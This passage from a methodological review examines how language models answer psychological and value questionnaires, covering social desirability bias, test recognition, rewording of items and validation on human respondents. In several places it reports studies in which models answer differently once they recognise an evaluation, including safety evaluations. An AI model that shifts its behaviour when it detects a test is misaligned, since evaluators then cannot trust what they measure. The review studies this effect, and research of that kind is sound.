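Scores rose on the four traits that people generally like to have and fell on neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low mood. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the human average to above about 88 percent of people. Salecha and colleagues conclude that language models have social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

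They tested the other models with one item per prompt and with ten. The shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for the older text-davinci-002, 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. The abstract compares GPT-4's 1.20 with Llama 3's 0.98, but the 1.20 comes from prompts with twenty items. With ten items per prompt, the two models shifted by nearly the same amount.

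Salecha and colleagues write that larger and more recent models show more bias. This is true within each company's models but not across companies, since Claude 3 Opus is newer than the GPT-4 version they tested and shifted much less. (The article dates all the experiments to between August and December 2023, which can't be right for Claude 3 Opus, because its version name contains a date in February 2024.)

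Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize the survey. Shown five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that models that recognize the survey more often also shift their answers more. GPT-4 and Llama 3 fit that pattern, but the two versions of Claude 3 shifted only about as much as the models that often failed to recognize the survey.

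A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been treating it as a test while answering, because being asked suggests the idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this point about research on whether models notice safety evaluations. Some of the studies it reviews find that noticing an evaluation changes behavior, in directions that vary between models, while another finds at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

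### Naming, reversing and rewording

Salecha and colleagues also told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers to single items then shifted about as far as they did when it saw five items without being told the survey's name. This is the study's strongest evidence that recognition matters, because when GPT-4 sees only one item, no other items can influence its answer.

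GPT-4's scores might also change because it agrees more often when the list is longer. To test this, the researchers wrote one version of the inventory in which agreement always raised the score for a trait and another in which agreement always lowered it. More frequent agreement would have raised GPT-4's conscientiousness score on the first version and lowered it on the second. Instead, its scores moved toward the desirable end on both, by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on the first and 0.54 on the second.

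A tendency to agree with items may still explain some of the gap between these figures. If that tendency is constant, it would affect the two versions in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels it and leaves a shift of about 0.85. But the reversed items also contained negations, and a model that sometimes misreads negations would show a smaller shift for that reason alone. The same check can't be run on the published PVQ and MFQ because they have no reverse-scored items.

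Salecha and colleagues then paraphrased the items by hand to test whether the models were relying on memorized versions, and found a similar shift. If the shift had depended on the published wording, paraphrasing should have removed or at least reduced it. Randomizing the order of the items also made little difference, so the models were not simply following a memorized sequence.

A model could still recognize the kind of test from the paraphrases. "I tend to keep my thoughts to myself" rewords "I see myself as someone who is reserved", but it is just as obviously a personality item, and five items like it still look like a personality test. A model could have learned how people present themselves on such tests without learning any particular one.

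A model wouldn't need to remember a questionnaire's scoring key to pick the attractive answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI and Google rated the desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9, and their average ratings correlated at 0.993. Such close agreement would be expected if the statement itself shows which answer is attractive.

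The paraphrase result also concerns only the difference between single items and batches. Suppose GPT-4 answered the original wording of an item with a 3 alone and a 4 in a batch, and the paraphrase with a 2 alone and a 3 in a batch. The shift would be one point for both wordings, even though the paraphrase got a lower answer each time. To find an effect of wording on the answers themselves, a researcher has to compare the answers to the two wordings directly and be sure that the paraphrase kept the meaning.

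Salecha and colleagues expect the bias to appear on other tests that are as popular as the Big Five, and therefore as common in training data. They think it may be weaker for less familiar constructs, or for those where neither end of the scale looks better, but they did not test this. An unpublished questionnaire about traits as desirable as those in the Big Five would test the effect of familiarity separately from that of desirability.

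### Whether earlier items pull later ones into line

When a model answers twenty items in one prompt, each answer depends on all the text before it, including the model's earlier answers. A model that has just rated itself as well organized is likely to rate itself as punctual too. Grouping the items could therefore change the answers even if the model never recognized them as a test.

A pull toward consistency would by itself only make the answers more alike, not more desirable. But GPT-4's answers to questions asked one at a time already leaned slightly toward the desirable end on four of the five traits, and in a batch each answer could reinforce that lean in the next. This could produce a large shift toward desirable answers even if GPT-4 was not reacting to being tested.

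The single-item scores are also a questionable baseline. The standard inventory mixes regular and reverse-scored items, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would score close to 3, the middle of the scale, on any trait with equal numbers of both. GPT-4's single-item score for extraversion is exactly 3.00. Part of the shift in the batch scores may therefore be a change from uninformative answers to coherent ones, rather than a distortion of candid answers. Miotto and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-3 when the prompt included earlier items and answers.

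To separate these explanations, a researcher needs conditions in which they predict different results:

| Condition | If the model reacts to a recognized test | If earlier answers pull later ones |
|---|---|---|
| One item, with the test named | Shift toward the desirable end | No shift |
| Twenty items shown, but only the last one answered | Shift toward the desirable end | Little or no shift |
| Nineteen unflattering answers already filled in before the last item | Shift toward the desirable end | Shift toward the undesirable end |

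Salecha and colleagues ran only the condition that named the test. Its result favors recognition, since telling GPT-4 about the test was enough to change its answers. It doesn't show that recognition caused the shift in the unnamed batches, because the name may also act as an instruction to answer like a typical test taker. The most direct check would be to fill in the earlier answers with unflattering ones, because recognition and the influence of earlier answers would then predict shifts in opposite directions. If both affected the model, its answers would probably fall in between, and comparing them with answers given after nineteen flattering ones would show how strongly earlier answers influence later ones.

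### Health questionnaires

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) compared single items with whole questionnaires, using questionnaires about health instead of personality. In April 2025, O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1, telling each model to answer as a random member of the public. The questionnaires were the GAD-7 for anxiety (maximum score 21), the PHQ-9 for depression (maximum 27), the AUDIT for alcohol use, and FANTASTIC, a lifestyle assessment (maximum 100). Higher scores are worse on the first three and better on FANTASTIC. He ran 100 trials of each combination.

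In the table, the number before the arrow is the average score when each item was sent in a separate call, and the number after it is the average when the whole questionnaire was sent in one prompt. The last column gives published human averages.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 (men), 3.2 (women) |
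| PHQ-9 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 2.7 (men), 3.1 (women) |
| AUDIT | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations, the model gave significantly healthier answers when shown the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini's indicated more drinking.

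In all 14 cases, the healthier score is also closer to the published human average, which suggests an alternative to O'Malley's explanation of social desirability bias. The prompt had asked for a random member of the public, and most people are fairly healthy, so the desirable answer and the typical answer lie in the same direction. A model would shift this way if it had learned the published averages, but also if it knew nothing about these questionnaires and took an isolated question about a symptom as a hint that the imagined person had it.

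GPT-4o mini's score on the AUDIT rose from below the human average to above it, which fits this explanation better than a bias toward socially desirable answers. However, one reversal in 16 is weak evidence.

O'Malley discusses other explanations. The longer prompt may push the model toward clinical language, or the mixture of items may balance out and draw answers toward the middle of the scale. The models may also choose middling answers when a single item gives them little information. On the GAD-7, the single-item answers averaged 1.9 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, not far above the midpoint of 1.5. On the AUDIT, however, all four models' single-item scores were well below 20, the midpoint of its 40-point scale, so a preference for middling answers can't explain all the results.

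He thinks the simplest explanation is that the models are reacting to being evaluated, largely because of Salecha and colleagues' controls, but says that his design can't establish this. The preprint, *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires*, went further, concluding that models under-report symptoms when they detect evaluation. As a control, he proposes surrounding each item with neutral filler items, so that the prompt is as long as a full questionnaire but doesn't reveal the questionnaire's purpose. Another option is to keep the length fixed and either state or conceal the purpose.

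### Questionnaires after a therapy session

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models using a protocol called PsAIch, in which the researcher plays a therapist and the model plays a client. Versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered a long series of open questions, then completed more than twenty psychological questionnaires, with the questions given either one per turn or all at once. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

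The researchers report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a questionnaire when given all its questions at once, and then answered near the healthy end of the scale. In extended-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 on the GAD-7 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they came together. On a worry questionnaire, its score dropped from 80, the maximum, to 16.

Gemini often identified the questionnaires too but continued to report symptoms. Gemini 3.0 Pro's GAD-7 score rose from 15 to 19 when it saw the whole questionnaire, and the faster version's rose from 7 to 16. Grok wasn't consistent either, and one version's score on an autism questionnaire went from 15 to 40 out of 50. These figures are single scores for each product mode and format, and the paper gives no recognition rates for this part of the study, so it can't show how strongly recognition was correlated with healthy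 answers.

A later experiment in the same paper, added in the July 2026 version, consisted of 100 sessions and included a direct question about recognition. The interviewer always gave the GAD-7 one item per turn, and only the interviewer's manner varied. The average score was 13.1 with a warm, supportive therapist, 14.0 with a therapist who asked the model to restate its answers in a more balanced way, and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. In another group, the interviewer invited the model to say if claiming feelings would be misleading, and all 24 sessions with numerical answers scored 0.

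When asked afterwards, the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that recognition can't explain the differences in score. This seems right, because a model that can name the questionnaire may score anywhere from zero to the range clinicians call severe, depending on the conversation before it.

This doesn't rule out an effect of recognition, because there were no sessions without recognition for comparison. The models were also asked about recognition only after the seventh item, when the whole questionnaire was already in the conversation, so they may not have identified it while answering the first items. Because earlier items stay in the conversation, asking one item per turn also hides the questionnaire less well than the separate sessions that Salecha and colleagues used.

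### Value and moral questionnaires

No published study appears to have run this full test on the PVQ, the MFQ or any other value questionnaire. It would require presenting items singly, in batches and with the questionnaire named, and measuring whether the model recognizes the questionnaire. Studies usually use only one format. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), for example, gave four models a newer version of the MFQ in eight languages, always with one item per prompt.

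*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares presenting items singly and in batches to check whether the moral profile depends on presentation, not to test for recognition. It also reverses the numbers on the answer scale and finds that this alone can change the scores. To attribute a shift to recognition, a researcher would have to show that it is larger than the shift from such a trivial change.

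*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that mentioning a test affects how models express values outside questionnaires. It measures how far a model's own values bias its answers to other questions. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior, the bias fell in almost every model. Without the note, most of the models rarely mentioned being evaluated. This is not good evidence that they failed to recognize a test, because the published summaries of a model's reasoning can leave such remarks out, as a comparison with the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

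The findings on personality and health may not carry over to values, where the desirable answer is often less clear. Almost everyone would rather be calm than anxious, but people disagree about whether respecting tradition is better than seeking excitement. The format may also matter. *Value Portrait* (2025) argues that the PVQ reduces socially desirable answers because it asks people to judge similarity rather than agree with statements.

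Comparisons between questionnaires and other measures of values also give conflicting results about which values models underreport. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), cites evidence that models avoid endorsing hedonism when asked directly but express it in response to indirect prompts. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' PVQ answers with the probabilities those models gave to possible replies to real users' questions. In all eight, power ranked higher in the replies than on the questionnaire, as expected if models underreport it when asked. But hedonism ranked lower in the replies, the opposite of the pattern described in the review.

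A recognition test on the PVQ would need predictions for individual items. On a scale where 6 means most important, the published European average for the portrait about being rich is 3.10. Suppose a model answers 2 when it sees this portrait alone. If it answers 3 when it sees all 21 portraits, it has moved toward the typical person's answer, whereas if it answers 1, it has moved toward what many people would consider the more admirable answer. The portrait about equal treatment, with an average of 4.97, would be much less useful, because a rise from 4 to 5 would move toward both.

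## Rewording familiar items

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and reword the items to see whether the answers depend on the published wording. But rewording an item usually changes more than its familiarity.

### Two ways to reword an item

A paraphrase rewords a familiar item but leaves its meaning and the construct it measures as obvious as before. A cue-reduced item is also reworded, but without the words that reveal the construct.

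A paraphrase of the PVQ portrait about being rich might read: "Being wealthy matters to her. She would like plenty of money and costly possessions." This replaces the published wording, including the opening "It is important to her", which begins many of the portraits and may be enough to identify the questionnaire. The portrait is still clearly about wealth, and a reader who knows Schwartz's theory will still assign it to power.

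Song and colleagues wrote a cue-reduced version of the same portrait. The person in it cares that their bank balance grows every year and wants a house, car and watch "that most people could never afford". This version omits the words "rich", "money" and "expensive", so the reader has to infer the interest in wealth from examples. The answer scale is the same, and identifying with the portrait still counts toward power.

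The meaning has shifted a little, though. A careful saver with no taste for luxury could identify with the growing bank balance, perhaps because she wants security rather than power. Wanting things that most people could never afford is also a stronger wish than wanting expensive things. A model might rate this version lower than the original for that reason alone.

| | Original | Paraphrase | Cue-reduced item |
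|---|---|---|---|
| Published wording | Present | Gone | Gone |
| Construct | Obvious | Obvious | Harder to recognize |
| Meaning | | The same, if the writer succeeds | Roughly the same |

A difference between answers to the original item and the paraphrase suggests an effect of the published wording, while a difference between answers to the paraphrase and the cue-reduced item suggests an effect of how obvious the construct is. Researchers who compare only the original and the cue-reduced item cannot separate the two effects.

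### Writing and checking the versions

One paraphrase per item isn't enough, because every wording has its own quirks. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), averages a model's answer distributions over a set of paraphrases of each WVS question. The results are mainly of historical interest, since the model was Google's PaLM from 2022. The thesis also reports that LaMDA, another Google model of that time, gave diverging answers to questions about family that differed mainly in whether they used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Asking how unimportant something is suggests that it is unimportant, so a paraphrase that swaps these words isn't quite equivalent to the original.

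A reworded item must also keep the original's scoring direction and make an equally strong claim. "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is reverse-scored for extraversion, and so is the version by Song and colleagues, "lets others do most of the talking at gatherings". If they had written an item about speaking up at gatherings, a model's tendency to agree with statements would have raised its extraversion score rather than lowered it, and a researcher could have mistaken the change for an effect of familiarity.

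Rewording should also keep the point of view the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments of moral dilemmas by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The dilemmas came in several versions with the same underlying conflict. For 37.9 percent of them, the judgment stayed the same under superficial changes to the text but flipped when the narrative point of view changed. A PVQ portrait rewritten in the first person, as "I want to be rich", could therefore get a different answer for reasons unrelated to memory.

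People then need to check the reworded items. Asking them whether two items mean the same is a fairly weak test, because many will say yes to anything close. A better question is whether someone could reasonably answer 5 to one item and 3 to the other. An even better test is to give the original to a random half of a group and the new version to the other half. Few people have memorized the PVQ, so a difference between the halves must come from the meaning or from chance. If people rate the new version half a point lower, the same drop in a model's rating is not evidence of contamination.

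Next, the researcher repeats the recall test on the new text, because the new wording may match another published version of the questionnaire. The researcher can also show the model a few reworded items in a separate session and ask where they come from. If the model names the PVQ, it still recognizes the questionnaire despite the rewording. Models probably also recognized the paraphrased personality items used by Salecha and colleagues.

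The last step is to measure how much the answers vary among paraphrases that people consider equivalent. Suppose a model rates the original portrait about being rich at 3.1 on average, where 6 means most important, and five paraphrases at 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.2. The paraphrases average 2.72 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the original is only about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, and one paraphrase scored higher than the original. This item therefore provides no good evidence that the familiar wording affected the answer, even though the original score is very close to the published European average of 3.10, which the model could have learned.

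The evidence can accumulate over a whole questionnaire. If the model responds to the original wording as it does to any other, the original should get the highest or lowest of the six scores for about a third of the items, which is about 13 of the 40 on the longer PVQ. If it did so for 30 items, the model would clearly be responding differently to the published wording.

### How much answers vary between wordings

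Answers change with wording often enough that *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) advises against treating a model's answer to a political or value question as a stable belief until the answer has stayed the same across rewordings that preserve the question's meaning. The paper also recommends reporting the effects of these rewordings separately from those of surface changes, because the two reveal different weaknesses.

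*The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 WVS questions to language models using eight different prompts. The eight answers differed for 56.3 percent of the questions. Most of the differences were small, however. For 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it.

The most detailed paraphrase experiment on value questions is by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They took 62 WVS questions on topics such as trust, democracy and what is morally justifiable. Gemini 1.5 Flash paraphrased each question and also wrote a version with five words replaced by synonyms. The researchers checked these by hand and corrected errors. They also created versions with typing errors and versions with the answer options in reverse order. Nine models answered every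 version 25 times.

For each question, the researchers compared the 25 answers to the original with the 25 answers to the altered version, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two are identical. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, which presents software for running such tests, list the share of questions with a divergence of zero:

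| Model | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Random typos | Reversed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
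| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

On average, a paraphrase changed the distribution of answers to 64 percent of the questions. Random typos changed it for 59 percent, even though they leave most of the published wording in place. For Llama 3.3 70B, typos had a larger effect than paraphrasing. Most of the instability therefore does not need to be explained by memorization of the WVS.

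Some of the change in answers after rewording may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers "very important" 24 times out of 25 and "rather important" once. If its true chance of a stray answer is 4 percent, a second batch of 25 answers to the same question will contain exactly one stray answer only 38 percent of the time. The other 62 percent of the time, the two batches differ and the question counts as unstable. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smaller models often gave different answers to the same prompt, but they did not collect a second batch of answers to the original questions, which would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

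These shares also reflect only whether the divergence is zero, not how many scale points the answers moved or whether they moved away from the published results. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, get more detail by using two measures. One is the share of questions on which the most likely answer changes. The other is the distance between the full distributions, which also registers a shift from 90 percent to 60 percent for the same answer. They left the WVS items unchanged and varied the prompt style and the order and labels of the answer options. The answers still varied widely, whether the researchers took them from the generated text or from the option probabilities.

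These models are all old now, and the larger ones were generally steadier, so current models may vary less. No one seems to have published an experiment that gives a model several equivalent paraphrases of the PVQ or the MFQ and compares how much its scores differ among the paraphrases with how much they differ from its scores on the original wording.

### When the answers ought to change

If a model answers a paraphrase just as it answered the original item, the published wording probably doesn't matter much. But the model may have responded to the general topic more than to the item's specific meaning. Researchers can check this by changing the meaning while keeping nearly all the words.

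In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 published moral scenarios. In one, a person sets traps to kill stray cats, and the reworded version changes the cats to rats. The researchers randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

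| | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and altered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People rated a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

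A model could produce this result because it had memorized the scenarios with their ratings and failed to account for the changed word, or because it had never seen the scenarios but was insensitive to small changes in wording. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalize from similar text rather than similar meaning, which is consistent with both explanations, and they had no unpublished scenarios to distinguish between them. Some altered scenarios are also bizarre, such as one in which a person closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The prompt included a warning that strange words were not errors, but a model may still have treated them as errors.

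Newer models may well detect such changes more often. A researcher can check this with little extra work by adding a few items with altered meanings to the paraphrase test. If the model's answers to those items don't change either, its stable answers to the paraphrases prove little. The study also shows the value of collecting human answers to both versions, which researchers need in order to judge how much the ratings should have changed.

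### Rewriting 84 items

Song and colleagues ran the largest rewriting experiment on a value questionnaire. They wrote cue-reduced versions of all 40 portraits in the longer PVQ and all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory. They then gave the old and new items to eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They wanted to know why models answer items that measure the same construct so similarly. Other researchers have taken this consistency as evidence of stable dispositions, but a model could also produce it by inferring what each item measures and answering accordingly.

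Their main example is the extraversion item "is talkative", which became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The new version describes a concrete behavior instead of naming the trait. Like the reworded portrait about being rich, it is also more demanding, because many talkative people stop when everyone else does.

Two checks showed that the constructs had become harder to recognize. In one, an embedding model matched each item to the most similar construct definition. It chose correctly for 31 of the 40 original PVQ portraits but only 17 of the rewritten ones. On the personality items, the number fell from 34 to 21 out of 44. In the other, the eight models were given an item and a construct definition and had to classify whether the item measured that construct. Their average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the personality items but only from 0.70 to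 0.63 on the portraits. So the rewriting removed much of the telltale vocabulary from the portraits, but the models could still identify the values almost as well as before.

The outcome measure was eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that the constructs explain:

η² = variation between constructs / total variation

Suppose a model gives 2 and 3 to two power items and 5 and 6 to two universalism items. The overall mean is 4, and the squared distances of the scores from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the total variation is 10. The variation between constructs is calculated the same way, but with each score replaced by its construct's mean. The two means are 2.5 and 5.5, both 1.5 away from 4, so each of the four items contributes 2.25, for a total of 9. Dividing this by the total variation gives an eta-squared of 0.9. If the model had instead given 2 and 5 to the power items and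 3 and 6 to the universalism items, the means would be 3.5 and 4.5, and eta-squared would be 0.1.

A high value means that a model gives similar scores to items for the same construct and different scores to items for different constructs. Even random scores produce some apparent structure. With K constructs and N items, the expected value under random assignment is (K − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0.231 (9/39) for the PVQ and 0.093 (4/43) for the Big Five Inventory.

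| Model | PVQ, original → rewritten | Big Five, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.715 → 0.520 | 0.733 → 0.306 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.598 → 0.325 | 0.513 → 0.315 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.580 → 0.607 | 0.323 → 0.290 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.339 → 0.506 | 0.619 → 0.115 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.669 → 0.426 | 0.519 → 0.134 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.601 → 0.463 | 0.787 → 0.532 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.510 → 0.322 | 0.146 → 0.108 |
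| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.200 → 0.286 | 0.300 → 0.128 |
| Average | 0.526 → 0.432 | 0.492 → 0.241 |

On the personality items, eta-squared fell in all eight models, and about 63 percent of the structure above chance level disappeared. On the PVQ, eta-squared fell in five models and rose in three, and about 32 percent of the structure disappeared on average.

Song and colleagues tested the average change by reversing the signs of the eight models' changes in all 256 possible combinations. For the personality items, all eight changes were falls, so no other combination gives as large an average fall. The p-value is therefore 1/256, or 0.004, the lowest the test can give with eight models. For the PVQ, 20 of the 256 combinations give a fall at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.078. The test treats the models as independent, but they come from only four families, and models in one family probably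 share much of their training data. Both results are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than their p-values suggest.

Song and colleagues describe the evidence that obvious constructs contribute to consistent answers as strong for the personality inventory and suggestive for the PVQ, which seems fair. The modest effect on the PVQ could mean that recognition matters less for values, or that the rewriting didn't do enough, since the models could still recognize most of the values.

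Eta-squared doesn't show whether a model's value profile changed. A model could lower its score on every item by a point and keep the same eta-squared. Song and colleagues compared profiles using rank correlations between the original and rewritten versions, which averaged 0.72 for values and 0.65 for personality traits. The correlations between long and short published versions of the same questionnaires were 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. Rewriting all 40 portraits therefore changed the order of a model's values about as much as switching to the 21-item PVQ did. If memorized wording had a large effect on how these models rank values, the rewritten portraits should have changed the ranking more than the shorter questionnaire did.

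### Before and after instruction tuning

Song and colleagues also compared four instruction-tuned models with their base models, the pretrained versions before instruction tuning. Both models in a pair learned from the same pretraining text, including any copies of the PVQ in it. Base models often fail to answer a questionnaire in the required format, so the researchers computed scores from the probabilities of the numbered answer options, with the options in both orders. The table shows eta-squared for the PVQ.

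| Pair | Original items, base → tuned | Rewritten items, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.485 → 0.642 | 0.476 → 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.194 → 0.523 | 0.457 → 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.490 → 0.748 | 0.463 → 0.449 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.499 → 0.540 | 0.417 → 0.425 |
| Average | 0.417 → 0.613 | 0.453 → 0.447 |

Instruction tuning made answers to the original portraits more consistent in all four pairs, by an average of 0.196. Average consistency on the rewritten portraits hardly changed. The gain was smaller on the rewritten portraits in every pair, which gives a p-value of 0.0625 (1/16), again the lowest possible with four pairs. Song and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning probably strengthens value-specific answers when the value is easy to recognize. Tuning also raised ratings for benevolence by an average of 1.08 points and for universalism by 0.98, though both barely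 changed in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The base models provide a more direct test of contamination. If the consistent answers came straight from text memorized in pretraining, these models should have become less consistent when the items were reworded. Three of them lost a little consistency, between 0.01 and 0.08, and the base version of Gemma 3 4B gained a lot. The large losses, of 0.28 and 0.30, were in two of the tuned models. This makes it less likely that the consistent answers to the PVQ came straight from memorized text. Memory could still play a part, because instruction tuning may teach a model to use knowledge that its base version has but doesn't apply, and the tuning data may themselves contain questionnaires.

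Tuning, by contrast, had no consistent effect on the personality items, and all four base models lost structure when the items changed, from 0.379 to 0.192 on average. The cause of this loss must already be present after pretraining. It could be memory of the inventory or the ability to understand a word like "talkative".

### Memory, reading or a different item

The rewritten items were both unfamiliar and less transparent, so eta-squared may have fallen because the models couldn't recall the items, because they couldn't as easily tell what the items measured, or both. Song and colleagues draw their conclusion about the cues in the items and don't claim to have measured memory.

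On the personality items, eta-squared was 0.492 for the published wording and 0.241 for the cue-reduced version. Giving the same eight models ordinary paraphrases, such as "talks a lot", would help to show how much of this fall came from changing the published wording and how much from making the construct less obvious. If eta-squared stayed near 0.49 for the paraphrases, most of the fall would be due to the less obvious construct. If it dropped to about 0.24, nearly all of the fall would be due to the change in wording.

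A third possibility is that the new items measure the same thing less well. The two checks on the rewriting relied on an embedding model and the language models themselves. The appendix on the experiment reports no answers from people and no human ratings of equivalence. The rewritten items describe specific behavior, and people may be less consistent in specific behavior than in how they describe themselves in general. For conscientiousness, "does a thorough job" became an item about reading a document to the last page before signing it, and "tends to be disorganized" became one about hunting for keys and paperwork nearly every morning. Plenty of people do both, so eta-squared might fall for human respondents too, even though they have neither memorized the inventory nor gone through instruction tuning.

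The same change causes a problem specific to language models, because a chatbot doesn't lose keys or put off laundry. If it answers "disagree strongly" to every item about things it doesn't do, it gets the lowest score on regular items and the highest on reverse-scored ones, so its scores for a single trait spread apart. That would lower eta-squared even if memory and recognition played no part. The Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-scored items and asks about the respondent directly, whereas the PVQ has none and asks about someone else. This could be one reason the personality results fell so much further.

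Rewriting the PVQ may also have made some items measure values less directly. The original portraits describe what a person considers important, while many of the new ones describe only what the person does. For example, a portrait about caring for nature became one about someone who recycles, rides a bicycle and gives money to replant forests, but a person can care deeply about nature and still drive to work. Giving both sets of portraits to a few hundred people would show how much of the fall in eta-squared comes from such changes in meaning.

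## Writing new items and checking them on people

An item written from scratch has no published wording for a model to recall, so it makes a cleaner comparison than a rewritten one. However, it is harder to know what a new item measures. Suppose a model scores 2 on the PVQ's power portraits and 4 on a set of new power items. Familiarity with the PVQ may have lowered the first score, but the new items may also describe ordinary self-confidence, which many people have without wanting power over anyone. The model's answers alone can't show why the scores differ.

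As with reworded items, the model's answers are compared with people's. If people who score high on the familiar power items also score high on the new ones, the two sets measure much the same thing. The model's rise from 2 to 4 may then reflect familiarity, but only if people's scores don't rise similarly.

### From a definition to a tested item

Writing a new item begins with a definition of the construct. Schwartz's definition of power covers status and control, so a researcher might write the portrait "She likes colleagues to check with her before they decide anything." This follows the PVQ's format without naming status or control. It could still fail to measure power, because a careful accountant might identify with it out of worry about mistakes.

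Next, the researcher gives the new and the familiar items to the same people, with the familiar ones last so that they don't give away the subject. For each new item, the researcher calculates how closely people's ratings follow their questionnaire scores. Suppose five people have PVQ power scores of 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 and 5, and they rate the new portrait 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

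where n is the number of people and d is the difference between a person's two ranks. Only the second and third people change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Single items rarely come anywhere near this.

The researcher keeps the items that correlate more strongly with the intended value than with other values. A second group of people should then answer these items, because some of those that did best in the first group did so by chance. Finally, the researcher splits the surviving items at random, publishes one part so that others can inspect it, and withholds the rest for testing future models.

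### Five answers to each of 104 questions

*Value Portrait* followed many of these steps, using questions that people had actually asked. Its researchers selected 104 queries from about 1.1 million, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the Dear Abby advice column. GPT-4o then wrote five responses of 25 to 50 words to each query, with instructions to make them differ and divide opinion, for a total of 520 query-response pairs.

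The researchers had first tried to write responses that expressed particular values. Of the 80 responses, only 9 appealed more to people who held the intended value. One response, meant to express power, advised a lonely user to join influential circles to raise their social standing. The researchers thought it was too forced and exaggerated for many people to relate to, whatever their values.

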